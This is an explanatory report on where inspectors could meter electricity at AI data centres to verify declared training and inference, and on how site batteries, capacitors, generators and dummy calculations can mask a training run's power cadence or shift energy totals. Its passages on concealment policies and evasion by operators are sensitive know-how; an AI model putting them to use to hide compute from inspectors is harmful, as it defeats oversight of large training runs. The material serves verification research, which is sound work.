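# Where to Meter Power When Verifying AI Workloads at Sites with Batteries

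## How power reaches an AI chip and what an inspector can read from it

Power metering is a proposed way for an outside inspector to check what a data centre does with its AI chips. Such checks are needed where a law or treaty restricts large training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. US Executive Order 14110, for example, for a time required companies to report any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Training and inference (the use of a finished model to answer requests) run on the same chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), so an inspector cannot learn what the chips are doing by counting them. The data centre's operator can declare what they are doing, but the inspector has no reason to trust the declaration.

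Electricity is a natural thing to measure because every operation on a chip uses energy, and a sensor outside the chip can detect the flow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists analogue sensors such as power meters as one of six layers of verification that states could build, alongside security features in chips, network taps, whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work. On-chip telemetry, the readings a chip takes of itself, reaches the inspector only through the operator's software. An off-chip meter avoids this weakness because the inspector owns it and it is physically separate from the chips. However, the inspector has to infer what a chip did from the power it drew, and batteries or capacitors between the chip and the meter can change the pattern the meter records.

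### The path from the grid to the chip

A large data centre takes in alternating current at thousands of volts and converts it to direct current at roughly one volt for its chips. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) maps the steps between. A transformer at the grid connection lowers the voltage to the 480-volt class. Switchgear, the breakers and switches that join and isolate circuits, passes the power to an uninterruptible power supply, a converter with batteries that keeps the site running during an outage. Distribution boards then feed the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. In or beside each rack, a power shelf converts the supply to direct current, conventionally at 48 volts. Converters on the server board lower that to about 12 volts, and voltage regulators next to the chip lower it to the voltage the chip uses.

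Every stage loses some energy. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the losses at 2–3% in site distribution, 2–4% in the uninterruptible supply, 4–6% in the rack power supply and 8–12% in the voltage regulators. Together, these losses leave 77–85% of the electricity on this path for the chip, and cooling uses additional power. Two accurate meters at opposite ends of the path will therefore give different readings even at a site with no batteries.

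A store, meaning any battery or capacitor that can absorb and release energy, can sit at several points between the grid and the chip. A site battery sits on the operator's side of the grid meter and serves the whole site or one hall. The uninterruptible power supply has its own batteries. Closer to the chip, there are capacitors inside the power shelf and backup battery units in or beside the rack. Small capacitors on the server board handle the fastest changes in load. The industry is moving from 48 to 800 volts inside the rack, because a one-megawatt rack at 48 volts would need about 20,000 amperes. Song and colleagues expect direct-current distribution to let storage interact directly with the racks and respond faster to changes in their load.

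*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta site with about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. The site has five buildings of four halls each, and every hall has three main switchboards of about 3 megawatts each. Below them, power panels rated at up to 197.5 kilowatts feed racks of 36 GPUs. The table shows where the four metering points, the places where an inspector could measure power or current, are in this layout. "Upstream" means nearer the grid and "downstream" nearer the chip.

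| Metering point | Position | Stores that may lie downstream | Meters at a site of Meta's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Upstream of the site battery | All of them | A few |
| Inside the site | Between the site battery and the racks | Rack batteries, power-shelf and board capacitors | About 60 at the main switchboards, more at the panels |
| Rack | Input to the power shelf | Rack batteries, power-shelf and board capacitors | About 2,300 |
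| Accelerator | Supply to the individual GPU | Board capacitors | About 83,000 |

### Why training has a beat

A large training job divides each batch of data among thousands of chips. Each chip computes how the model should change based on its share of the data, and then all the chips exchange and combine their results before any can begin the next step. Power is high while the chips compute and lower while they communicate. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) attributes the site-wide power swings to the global barrier at the end of each step, where every chip must wait for all the others. As a result, the power draw of thousands of chips rises and falls together instead of averaging out.

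Suppose each of 83,000 GPUs alternates between 960 watts and a level 30% lower, a swing of 288 watts. If the barrier keeps them in lockstep, their total power swings by about 24 megawatts. If each chip kept its own time, most of the swings would cancel, and the total would fluctuate with the square root of the number of chips, or by something like 0.1 megawatts. Real chips fall between these cases, but close to the lockstep case. Ardestani and colleagues saw the peaks of different GPUs diverge by milliseconds even in synchronous training, and the swings still added up to a site-level problem.

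The cadence is the regular repetition of high and low power, and the swing is the difference between the two levels. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) built a statistical model of this pattern to study grid stability. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adopted the model for verification. In its version, a run completes between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles a second, spends 55–80% of each cycle in the high phase, and drops by about 30% of peak power in the low phase. It also adds a slow drift to the cadence, because one overheating GPU or congested link delays all the other chips, and such faults last from seconds to hours. On a plot of power against frequency, the cadence appears as a narrow line that shifts over time.

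These figures are less settled than they appear from a single model. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on damping such swings, reports that large clusters may shed 80–95% of their load in fractions of a second. Mughees and colleagues describe falls towards an idle floor of 20–25% and also consider communication periods of 25–50 milliseconds, which would mean 20–40 cycles a second. By contrast, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) shows GPU power in a real training run holding steady, with sharp drops only when the system saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model so far. Part of the spread probably comes from differences in sampling rate, because slow sampling averages out a one-second cycle. Part of it reflects real differences between jobs, since the swing comes from communication that does not overlap with computation and is smaller in jobs that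 overlap the two well. Checkpoints and stalls add slower, deeper dips, which *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also attributes to GPUs waiting for one another.

Inference usually has no such beat. A chip serving a language model computes intensively while reading the prompt, then draws less power while generating the answer piece by piece, and idles between requests. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) models inference power as movement among these states, and *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak* (2026) identifies differences between requests, rather than synchronised computation, as the driver of the load. Generation steps have a rhythm, but it keeps changing because the server adds and removes requests at every step, so the power fluctuations spread over a broad band of frequencies. Fluctuations from separate groups of chips serving separate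 users also partly cancel, by the same square-root rule. Over hours, inference power follows users' habits, with daily and weekly peaks.

There is less evidence for the inference side of this contrast. Mughees and colleagues show measured GPU traces with repeated dips in training and irregular bursts in inference. Kimpson, Baker and Graham, however, had to build their own inference model and choose its amplitudes. They deliberately made its fluctuations large by treating the load as one large serving system with no cancellation between groups, which should make training harder to distinguish.

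### Three questions for a meter

An inspector might want to know whether training is taking place, how much computation ran, or whether the activity matches the declared work, meaning the computation that the operator says the hardware is doing. The inspector can't determine any of these from the size of the load alone. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, notes that 10,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 draw about 10 megawatts and that many other facilities draw as much.

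To tell whether training is taking place, an inspector looks for the repeating power pattern that synchronous training steps produce, whose frequency drifts over time. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's detector found this pattern in at least 96% of simulated runs when the operator made no attempt to hide it. The detector picks up a periodic schedule, so other machinery with a similar cycle can also trigger it, and training without synchronous steps is outside its scope. Failing to find the pattern is therefore weaker evidence against training than finding it is evidence for training.

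How much computation ran is a question about energy, and the physics is less helpful than it looks. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the power as

$$P(t) = r(t)\,F(t) + P_0(t),$$

where $F$ is the number of operations per second, $r$ the energy each operation costs, and $P_0$ everything else, such as idle draw and cooling. The meter records only $P$. The operator controls $r$, because the cost of an operation depends on the number format, the values in the calculation, the place where the data sits and the voltage of the chip. A thousand joules pays for 10^15 operations at one picojoule each and for twice as many at half a picojoule, and the two jobs can produce identical traces.

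A cheat can exploit this by running the declared work as cheaply as possible and spending the savings on something else. If the declared work comprises $C_{\text{dec}}$ operations, and each could plausibly cost anything from $r_{\text{lo}}$ to $r_{\text{hi}}$, then the energy budget allows hidden work of up to

$$C_{\text{hidden}} = \frac{(r_{\text{hi}} - r_{\text{lo}})\,C_{\text{dec}} + \Delta E_0}{r_{\text{hidden}}},$$

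where $\Delta E_0$ is the uncertainty in the overhead energy and $r_{\text{hidden}}$ the lowest cost of a hidden operation. More honest work gives more cover. Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, with a further limit for the machine time left free, gave a worst case of 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared format. (It can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format.) That figure is a deliberately cautious ceiling; a schedule the team constructed to match the expected energy hid at least 0.41. Extra powers for the inspector, such as re-running the declared work at an observed operating point, brought the bound down to 0.059.

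Baker and colleagues offer a way round part of this difficulty, which is to use meters only to count the hours during which chips are active. The inspector then works out how many chip-hours the declared work should have needed:

$$\text{chip-hours accounted for} = \frac{\text{declared operations}}{\text{peak operations per chip-hour} \times \text{utilisation}}.$$

A declared job of 10^24 operations, run at 50% utilisation on chips that can do 10^15 operations a second, needs about 556,000 chip-hours. If the site logged 700,000, the operator has to explain the other 144,000. The weak point in this calculation is the utilisation figure, which ranges from below 1% to around 90% across workloads and implementations. An operator who secretly reached 60% would finish the job in 463,000 chip-hours, leaving 93,000 for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues therefore want the inspector to assume a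 high utilisation, though this risks accusing honest operators whose code is slow.

To check whether the activity matches the declared work, an inspector needs the detailed shape of the power trace. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that an inspector could safely distinguish training from inference using only power and similar external measurements, because a state could tolerate slowing its training by 20% to make it resemble inference. They propose that, for a limited period, the inspector read the operator's code as it runs and record the power signature of approved work on the operator's own chips. Afterwards the inspector needs only the meter, and returns to the code if the trace differs from the recording or the approved work changes.

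A general classifier must recognise every way an operator might disguise training, whereas a signature check flags anything unlike the approved work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a signature check on a single GPU, where it flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained hidden training. The check's weakness is its reliance on a reference recording of the approved work. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may struggle to be sure they are seeing the true code, and Kimpson found that an operator who mixes some training into the reference recording can stop the check from detecting hidden training without triggering any alarm.

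### A few meters or one for every chip

Baker and colleagues describe a tradeoff between accuracy and equipment in choosing where to meter power. A few standard electricity meters may be enough to measure the draw of a whole data centre, but measuring individual chips precisely may require redesigning the server to fit a sensor between each chip and its power supply. The data-centre measurement has more error because it also includes other processors, network switches and cooling, so the inspector has to estimate their consumption and subtract it.

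At the Meta site, GPUs running at their planned limit of 960 watts each account for about 80 of the 150 megawatts. If the inspector subtracts the other 70 megawatts but can estimate them only to within 10%, the uncertainty is 7 megawatts, the draw of about 7,300 GPUs. In a rack, the GPUs take about 70% of the 49-kilowatt budget, so a 10% error on the rest equals the draw of one and a half GPUs per rack, or about 3,500 across the site if every error falls in the same direction.

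The drawback of metering each chip is the cost of the equipment. Small error bars may require a sensor for every data-centre AI chip, and Baker and colleagues note that Nvidia alone was expected to ship 1.5–2 million H100s in 2024. Scher and Thiergart think mass production of such sensors could take many months or a couple of years. Baker and colleagues suggest one sensor per rack as a compromise for an inspector who can accept larger errors. They consider off-chip methods in general best suited to agreements under which a small undeclared fraction of computing does little harm.

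This reasoning works best for totals. Cadence and signatures depend on when power is drawn, and an energy store can change that timing while leaving the day's total almost unchanged. Measuring them therefore depends on where the meters are relative to the stores, as well as on how many meters there are.

### What the operator controls

In the threat model of *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, the inspector chooses, installs and owns a tamper-evident meter, meaning that interference leaves a trace the inspector can find. The operator controls everything behind the meter: which jobs run and when, what other equipment shares the supply, and the power-delivery path itself, including any storage. The operator also knows how the detector works and what its alarm threshold is. If the meter is at the grid connection, the operator can therefore use the site's batteries, cooling plant and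 other computers to disguise a workload, whereas a probe on a GPU's supply limits the operator mainly to changing the software.

Baker and colleagues add that the operator might route power around the meter, so inspectors may have to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators.

An operator may also disturb the signal for legitimate reasons. Smoothing, which reduces the power swings that appear upstream, protects the grid and the site's own equipment. Meta's engineers smooth the load without a battery by running dummy calculations that fill the dips with up to 800 watts per GPU. Ardestani and colleagues report that this removed the training pulses from a region-scale cluster's power draw and slowed the application by less than 3%. A smooth trace therefore does not prove that an operator is cheating. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested their detector against partial smoothing, but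 not against an energy store large enough to flatten the load entirely, which they accept would erase any passive signature.

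## What a battery or capacitor hides from a meter, and for how long

A battery or capacitor between the chips and a meter filters some power fluctuations out of the meter's record. Very fast fluctuations still show up because the storage electronics need time to respond, and very slow ones do because the storage eventually runs full or empty. Fluctuations between these extremes can disappear from the record, and how wide this range is depends on the storage's response time, power rating and capacity.

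### The energy balance

Suppose an inspector places one meter upstream of a store and another downstream. Conservation of energy links the two readings at every moment:

$$P_{\text{up}}(t) = P_{\text{down}}(t) + P_{\text{charge}}(t) - P_{\text{discharge}}(t) + P_{\text{loss}}(t).$$

The charging term is the rate at which the energy in the store rises, the discharging term is the rate at which it falls, and the last term is the heat that the store and its converter give off. *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing* (Mohammadi, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent balance to simulate a data centre with a battery and a supercapacitor (a capacitor that holds far more energy than an ordinary one). The simulated battery loses 3% of the energy when charging and another 3% when discharging.

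With only the upstream meter, the inspector cannot separate the power the chips draw from the power flowing into or out of a battery or capacitor. If the meter reads 100 MW, the chips may be drawing 100 MW, or they may be drawing 115 MW while a battery supplies the other 15 MW. A meter on the battery's own connection would distinguish the two cases.

To smooth the load completely, the battery or capacitor has to supply the extra power when the chips draw more than their average and absorb the surplus when they draw less. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (You, Lou and Yang, 2026) points out that these deviations add up to zero over time, so it need not supply any net energy. It can keep smoothing indefinitely as long as its losses are replaced.

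### How much storage it takes to flatten the cadence

Take a training load that alternates between a high and a low level, with a swing of $S$ watts, a period of $T$ seconds and a share $d$ of each period at the high level. The average lies $S(1-d)$ below the high level. The store has to supply this difference for $dT$ seconds, so the energy it moves per cycle is

$$E_{\text{cycle}} = S\,T\,d\,(1-d).$$

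Suppose a site averages 100 MW and swings by 30 MW, between 85 and 115 MW, once a second. If it spends half of each cycle at the high level, flattening the swing takes 30 × 1 × 0.25 = 7.5 megajoules, or about 2 kilowatt-hours (kWh). One cycle every two seconds doubles this to about 4 kWh, which is still a tiny amount of energy for such a site.

The power requirement is much harder to meet, because the store must alternate between supplying 15 MW and absorbing 15 MW. *Privacy-Aware Smart Metering* (Giaconi, Gündüz and Poor, 2018) lists the Tesla Powerwall 2, a household battery that holds 13.5 kWh, more than six times the energy needed. But it delivers only 5 kW, so the site would need 3,000 of them. An operator who buys enough batteries to meet the power requirement will therefore usually have thousands of times the energy capacity needed to flatten the cadence.

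Response time is the other constraint. You and colleagues model each store as a lag: when the controller asks for a new power level, the output approaches it gradually, with a time constant $\tau$. If the store simply follows the load with this lag, the share of a fluctuation at frequency $f$ that remains upstream is

$$\frac{2\pi f\tau}{\sqrt{1+(2\pi f\tau)^2}}.$$

Mohammadi, Hoang and colleagues assume time constants of 0.08 seconds for the battery and 0.05 seconds for the supercapacitor. If the load fluctuates once a second, these lags would leave 45% of the fluctuation in the upstream record with the battery and 30% with the supercapacitor. Leaving less than 5% would require a time constant below about 8 milliseconds.

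The store mostly fails to smooth the edges of the wave. When the load jumps by 30 MW, a store with a lag of 0.05 seconds lets the whole jump through at first, and the upstream power then falls back to within 1.5 MW of the average in 0.15 seconds. A fast meter would record a train of short spikes at the wave's cadence, but a meter that averages over a second would hardly register them. Real edges are less sharp, because chips do not all switch at the same instant and the capacitors on the server boards absorb the fastest part of each change.

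A better controller can smooth power more effectively than the simple lag. Mohammadi, Hoang and colleagues added a correction tuned to the frequency of the oscillation they wanted to remove. In their simulation, the raw demand ranged from about 75 to 160 MW and included a regular oscillation with an amplitude of 20 MW at 0.5 cycles a second. A 40 MW battery and a 20 MW supercapacitor kept the grid power mostly between 120 and 130 MW, with brief excursions during the strongest bursts, and cut the oscillation to below 1 MW. The controller used by You and colleagues looks ahead over a short window, because fixed rules tend to leave larger deviations when workloads start, stop or change phase. A data-centre operator is well placed to look ahead because it schedules the jobs and could signal the battery before the power changes.

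The simulation by Mohammadi, Hoang and colleagues is good evidence that storage can remove a slow, regular oscillation, but weaker evidence about a real training cadence. The model calculated power only every 0.25 seconds, so it could not represent anything faster than two cycles a second, including the sharp edges of a training load. Each run also lasted only 300 seconds. At full power, the battery could have charged or discharged at most 3.3 megawatt-hours (MWh) in that time, out of 32 MWh of usable capacity, so the simulation did not test what happens when the battery runs out.

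Capacity starts to matter for slower fluctuations. Rearranging the formula shows that a store of usable capacity $E$ can flatten an even square wave with a period of up to $4E/S$. For a 30 MW swing, the longest period is about two minutes for the 0.24 MWh supercapacitor in the simulation, a little over four hours for the simulated battery, and 53 hours for a 400 MWh site battery. The site battery could therefore flatten a 30 MW difference between day and night, which takes 180 MWh, but not one between alternate weeks.

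### How far storage can shift an energy total

Averaging the energy balance over a window of length $W$ gives

$$\bar P_{\text{up}} = \bar P_{\text{down}} + \frac{E_{\text{end}}-E_{\text{start}}}{W} + \bar P_{\text{loss}},$$

where $E_{\text{start}}$ and $E_{\text{end}}$ are the energy in the store at the beginning and end. The difference between them cannot exceed the usable capacity $E$, so the store can shift the average upstream power by at most $E/W$, however cleverly the operator runs it. In short windows the power rating sets a tighter limit.

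The table applies this to the 100 MW site, assuming its 400 MWh battery has a power rating of 100 MW. The last column assumes that the inspector reads the battery's state of charge (how full it is) at the start and end of the window, each time to within 5% of capacity. The two errors can add up to at most 40 MWh.

| Window | Largest shift without charge readings | Largest error with charge readings |
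|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100 MW | 40 MW |
| 1 day | 16.7 MW (17%) | 1.7 MW (1.7%) |
| 1 week | 2.4 MW (2.4%) | 0.24 MW (0.24%) |
| 30 days | 0.56 MW (0.6%) | 0.06 MW (0.06%) |

A battery that can power the whole site for an hour hardly changes a monthly energy total. Reading its charge at the start and end of the metering window cuts the remaining uncertainty by a factor of ten, if the inspector can trust the readings. The battery's management system estimates charge from voltage and current, and the operator normally owns that system. The inspector could instead ask the operator to fully charge the battery at both times, or could meter the battery's connection throughout.

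Battery losses, by contrast, accumulate. To flatten the example site's cadence, the battery discharges an average of 7.5 MW and takes in slightly more. With losses of 3% each way, about 0.5 MW turns into heat. Over thirty days that is roughly 340 MWh, almost as much as the battery's capacity. An operator who exaggerated the losses could pass off some of the energy used for computing as battery heat, so to check monthly totals the inspector needs to know the battery's efficiency as well as its charge.

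The $E/W$ limit applies only to devices that store energy. A generator or solar array behind the meter supplies new energy, so the amount of energy use it can hide grows with time.

### Capacitors, backup batteries and site batteries

*Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies the energy stores in a data centre by response time and rating. The first three columns below follow that classification, and the last applies the limits worked out above.

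| Store | Response time | Typical rating | What it can take out of an upstream record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitors at the chip | Under a millisecond to milliseconds | Watts to kilowatts | The sharpest edges |
| Rack supercapacitors and backup battery units | Milliseconds to seconds | Kilowatts to tens of kilowatts | The cadence of a rack; with batteries, longer pauses too |
| Uninterruptible power supply | Under 20 milliseconds for backup, 0.5–10 seconds for grid services | Hundreds of kilowatts to megawatts | Pauses of seconds to minutes, and the cadence if its controls are fast enough |
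| Site battery | Minutes to hours | Megawatts to hundreds of megawatts | Changes over hours, and the cadence if its converters are fast enough |

A capacitor and a battery differ most clearly in how long a dip they can hide. For a rack of 36 GPUs that each swing by 288 watts, as in the Meta example, flattening a one-second cadence takes about 2.6 kilojoules of storage. If the same GPUs pause for a minute to save a checkpoint, hiding the dip takes about 620 kilojoules. A capacitor sized for the cadence would fill up early in the pause, and the rest of the dip would appear upstream. A backup battery unit can absorb far more energy, provided that its controls let it charge and discharge in normal operation and not only in an outage.

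The "minutes to hours" in the table describes what site batteries are usually for, such as reducing peak demand or covering an outage. Site batteries can react faster, as the simulated one does with its time constant of 0.08 seconds. But You et al. consider batteries less suited than supercapacitors to following fast fluctuations for long periods, which is why both simulations pair batteries with supercapacitors.

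The cost of wear on a battery or supercapacitor probably won't stop an operator determined to hide a workload's cadence from the meter. Mohammadi, Hoang and colleagues assume that wear costs $20 for each MWh that passes through the battery and $5 for each MWh that passes through the supercapacitor. Smoothing the example site's cadence moves about 360 MWh a day, counting both charging and discharging, so wear would cost $7,200 a day with the battery or $1,800 with the supercapacitor. The site buys 2,400 MWh of electricity a day, so wear would add about $3 or $0.75 to the cost of each MWh it buys.

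### Smoothing that changes the chip's own draw

An operator can also flatten the load without storing energy, by running dummy calculations like Meta's or by capping the chips' power during computation. These methods change $P_{\text{down}}$ rather than the charging and discharging terms in the energy balance.

If a battery has flattened the load, the inspector can recover the power swing by moving the meter downstream of the battery. If the chips draw steady power, there is no swing to measure at any point, even on the supply to an individual accelerator, and the inspector would have to look for some other sign of training.

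Batteries and dummy calculations can both flatten a site's power draw, but they leave different averages. At the example site, a battery produces a flat line at 100 MW plus losses, while dummy calculations that fill the dips completely produce one at 115 MW. However, an inspector with only an upstream meter sees one flat line and does not know what the average would have been without smoothing. Operators may also combine the methods. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, lists software measures, GPU power smoothing and rack-level storage as separate options for reducing the oscillations of AI training sites (cited in You et al.).

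### The same problem in a house

Engineers worked on hiding a load behind a battery well before anyone proposed power meters for AI verification. Smart meters typically report a household's electricity use every 1 to 30 minutes, and software can recognise individual appliances in the total if the readings are frequent enough. A householder can use a battery to obscure this record, much as a data-centre operator could use one to hide workloads from an inspector. The survey by Giaconi and colleagues mentions data centres as businesses whose power profile could reveal sensitive information to competitors.

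The simplest strategy is to hold the metered power constant. A perfectly flat record reveals only the long-run average, but it requires a very large battery. A "best-effort" policy keeps the metered power at its most recent value whenever the battery allows. The survey notes that this tends to remove the fast fluctuations and leave the slow ones. Another policy, load levelling, uses one normal target and switches to a higher or lower target when the battery is close to empty or full. Researchers have found attacks that recover the peaks of demand from these switches.

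To compare such policies without assuming any particular detection software, theorists use mutual information. Let $X_t$ be the energy that the appliances use in time step $t$ and $Y_t$ the energy that the meter records. Over $n$ steps, the leakage rate is the mutual information between load and readings, divided by the number of steps:

$$L = \frac{H(X^n)-H(X^n\mid Y^n)}{n}.$$

$H(X^n)$ is the entropy of the load, which measures in bits how uncertain an observer is about the load before reading the meter. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. $H(X^n\mid Y^n)$ is the uncertainty that remains after reading the meter, and the leakage is the reduction in uncertainty per time step. Leakage ranges from zero, when the readings are useless for working out the load, to the load's entropy per time step, when they determine the load completely.

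### A battery that holds one unit

Li, Khisti and Mahajan (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy for Smart Metering Systems with a Rechargeable Battery*, work through the smallest possible case. In each step the load is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the meter reading is also 0 or 1. The battery is lossless and holds at most one unit, so its charge $B_t$ follows

$$B_{t+1} = B_t + Y_t - X_t.$$

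If the householder ignores the battery and draws exactly what the appliances need, the leakage is one bit per step, the maximum.

The leakage again approaches one bit per step even under a policy that ignores the load, where the householder draws one unit whenever the battery is empty and nothing whenever it is full. Suppose the battery starts empty and the load is 0, 1, 1, 0. The readings are then 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, which match the load one step late after the first reading. This happens because each reading reveals the battery's charge, and two successive charges reveal the load between them.

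The best policy uses chance. If the battery is empty and the load is 1, the householder has to draw a unit. If it is full and the load is 0, the householder can't draw one, because there is nowhere to put it. In the other two cases both choices are possible, and the householder tosses a coin. Li and colleagues proved that no policy leaks less than this one, and that its leakage is

$$L = H(B-X) - H(B).$$

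The charge is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so $H(B)$ is 1 bit. The difference $B-X$ is −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. The leakage is therefore half a bit per step, which means a battery that can hold one step's demand halves the information leaked through the meter.

Under this policy, the meter readings are as irregular as the load and look statistically just like it, so an operator can hide something without producing a smooth record. Varodayan and Khisti found in *Smart Meter Privacy Using a Rechargeable Battery* that random policies can leak 26% less information than the best-effort policy. A battery installed to protect the grid would normally aim for a steady draw, but one run for concealment might deliberately add random fluctuations.

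### What a finite battery leaves visible

Arrieta and Esnaola (2017), in *Smart Meter Privacy via the Trapdoor Channel*, prove a limit on what the meter record can leak, whatever the pattern of load. Suppose the battery can store $l$ steps of peak demand. The householder divides time into blocks of $l$ steps and draws either nothing or the peak amount throughout each block. At least one of these choices is always feasible. The meter record then contains one yes-or-no choice per block, so it leaks at most $1/l$ bits per step.

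They also show that no battery policy can hide certain loads. Suppose the load stays at either zero or its peak for a whole block, and both cases produce the same meter record. Starting from the same charge, the battery would end the block with less energy in the peak case, and the difference would equal the energy the load uses over the block at peak. If this exceeds the battery's capacity, at least one case is physically impossible, and an observer who knows the starting charge can tell which case occurred.

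A load of $P$ watts that is either on or off can therefore stay hidden for at most $E/P$. For a 30 MW job, that is 13 hours and 20 minutes behind a 400 MWh battery and 29 seconds behind the 0.24 MWh supercapacitor. To keep the meter at its usual reading for the full time, the operator would have to start with a full battery, and recharging it afterwards would add the same amount of energy to the reading. However, the meter can reveal only that the load changed. If the operator shuts down 30 MW of inference at the moment a 30 MW training job starts, the average load stays the same even without a battery.

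The same arithmetic shows how much detail a large battery can remove from the meter record below that timescale. If the battery can absorb 13 hours and 20 minutes of the variable load, Arrieta and Esnaola's block policy involves fewer than two yes-or-no choices a day. The record would then leak less than two bits a day about everything that varied within the 30 MW.

On-site generation hides more of the load from the meter. *Smart Meter Privacy with Renewable Energy and an Energy Storage Device* (Giaconi, Gündüz and Poor, 2017) models a house with a renewable source and a battery that stores only renewable energy. Suppose the load and the source are each either on or off, and each is on at random half the time. Without a battery, the paper's formulas give a leakage of 0.31 bits per step if the utility doesn't know the source's output, and 0.5 bits if it does. With an unlimited battery, the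 leakage is zero whether or not the utility knows the output. In the paper's simulations, fairly small batteries came close to the unlimited case. An inspector therefore gains most from metering generators at sites with little storage.

### Which assumptions hold at a data centre

Several of the theory's assumptions also hold for AI sites. Energy is conserved and storage is finite at any scale, and the ratio of battery capacity to demand is similar. Household batteries can cover typical demand for a few hours, and a 400 MWh battery can run a 100 MW site for four. The theory also assumes that the meter is trustworthy and that the observer can record every change in power. This fits an inspector with a fast, tamper-evident meter better than a utility that collects readings every half hour. Because the observer in these models knows the load's statistics and often the battery policy, the leakage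 is an upper limit on what a less informed inspector could learn.

Li and colleagues, however, assume batteries that are better than real ones, with no losses and an instant response. At one cycle a second, response time is the main obstacle. On the other hand, the householders have less freedom than a data-centre operator. In most of the models, they have to meet demand immediately and may not waste energy to hide it. An operator can postpone jobs, move them to another site or use extra power by running dummy calculations.

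The largest mismatch is in the treatment of regular patterns. Li and colleagues split demand into a predictable periodic part and a random part, and leave out the periodic part because it does not affect privacy. That is reasonable for a house, where everyone knows demand rises in the evening. In a data centre, a periodic pattern may be the evidence the inspector is looking for, and the inspector does not know beforehand whether it is there. Liu, Khisti and Mahajan extended the theory to loads whose probabilities vary periodically, which is closer to the repeating cycle of a training run, but they still treat each step as an independent draw. Arrieta and Esnaola's limit does not assume independence and also covers periodic loads.

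Total leakage is also an awkward measure for an inspector with a single question. The answer to "is this site training?" is one bit at most, so even a record that leaks two bits a day could in principle contain it. A closer match is the test that Giaconi, Gündüz and Poor (2020), in *Smart Meter Data Privacy*, describe for an observer who wants to know one thing, such as whether the oven is on. The observer fixes an acceptable rate of false alarms and then makes the chance of a miss as small as possible. With many independent readings, that chance shrinks roughly as

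$$p_{\text{miss}} \approx 2^{-nD},$$

where $n$ is the number of readings and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the readings' distribution without the activity differs from their distribution with it.

Suppose that half of all readings are high during inference and 60% are high during training. Then $D$ is 0.029 bits, and about 340 readings reduce the chance of a miss to one in a thousand. If a battery lowers the training figure to 51%, $D$ falls to 0.00029 bits and the inspector needs about 34,500 readings. At two readings a second, that still takes less than five hours, and large training runs last for weeks. So a battery that removes most of the difference between training and inference may still fail to hide training, if the remaining difference persists. In practice the inspector would need longer, because successive power readings are not independent. The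 inspector would also have to know what the site's inference looks like through the same battery, and the operator has a strong incentive to keep that uncertain.

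## The meter at the grid connection

A meter at the grid connection records the net power that a site takes from the public grid. Lu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Battery-Assisted Operation of Hyperscale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage Interconnection Practices*, model it as the sum of the computing load, the cooling and the battery. With an on-site generator added, the reading is

$$P_{\text{grid}} = \frac{P_{\text{IT}}}{\eta} + P_{\text{cool}} + P_{\text{battery}} - P_{\text{gen}}.$$

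Here $P_{\text{IT}}$ is the power that reaches the computing equipment and $\eta$ is the efficiency of the site's power conversion. The battery term is positive while the battery charges and negative while it discharges.

A meter just inside the site battery would record only the first two terms, but some sites would need several meters to do this. *Vulcan Test Platform* (Vaidhynathan, Prabakar and colleagues, 2025) describes a 70 MW design in which the battery, generators, computers and cooling plant all branch off one 23-kilovolt distribution system, each behind its own breaker. At such a site, metering "inside the battery" means metering every branch that feeds computers or cooling.

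The same design has two utility feeds, one carrying the load and one unused. An inspector who metered only the active feed would miss any power the operator drew through the other. The grid-connection reading therefore has to be the sum of simultaneous readings from all feeds.

Generators need meters too, and generators may be some distance from the data centre. Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) built the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, xAI also bought a former power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and linked the two sites with medium-voltage lines. Electricity arriving over these lines does not pass through the data centre's grid meter.

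### Site batteries in use today

NVIDIA's *Designing Production-Ready Battery Energy Storage Systems for AI Factories* lists several uses for a site battery. The battery absorbs load swings that remain after rack-level and chip-level smoothing, keeps the site running through voltage dips, and coordinates on-site generators. It also lets the site cut its grid demand on request, which can shorten the wait for a grid connection.

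Cutting demand on request is called demand response. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) explains that a data centre with a battery can do this without slowing its computers, by discharging the battery to lower demand at the meter. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which supplies power to the Memphis area, made a demand-response programme one of its conditions for supplying xAI (LPM, 2024).

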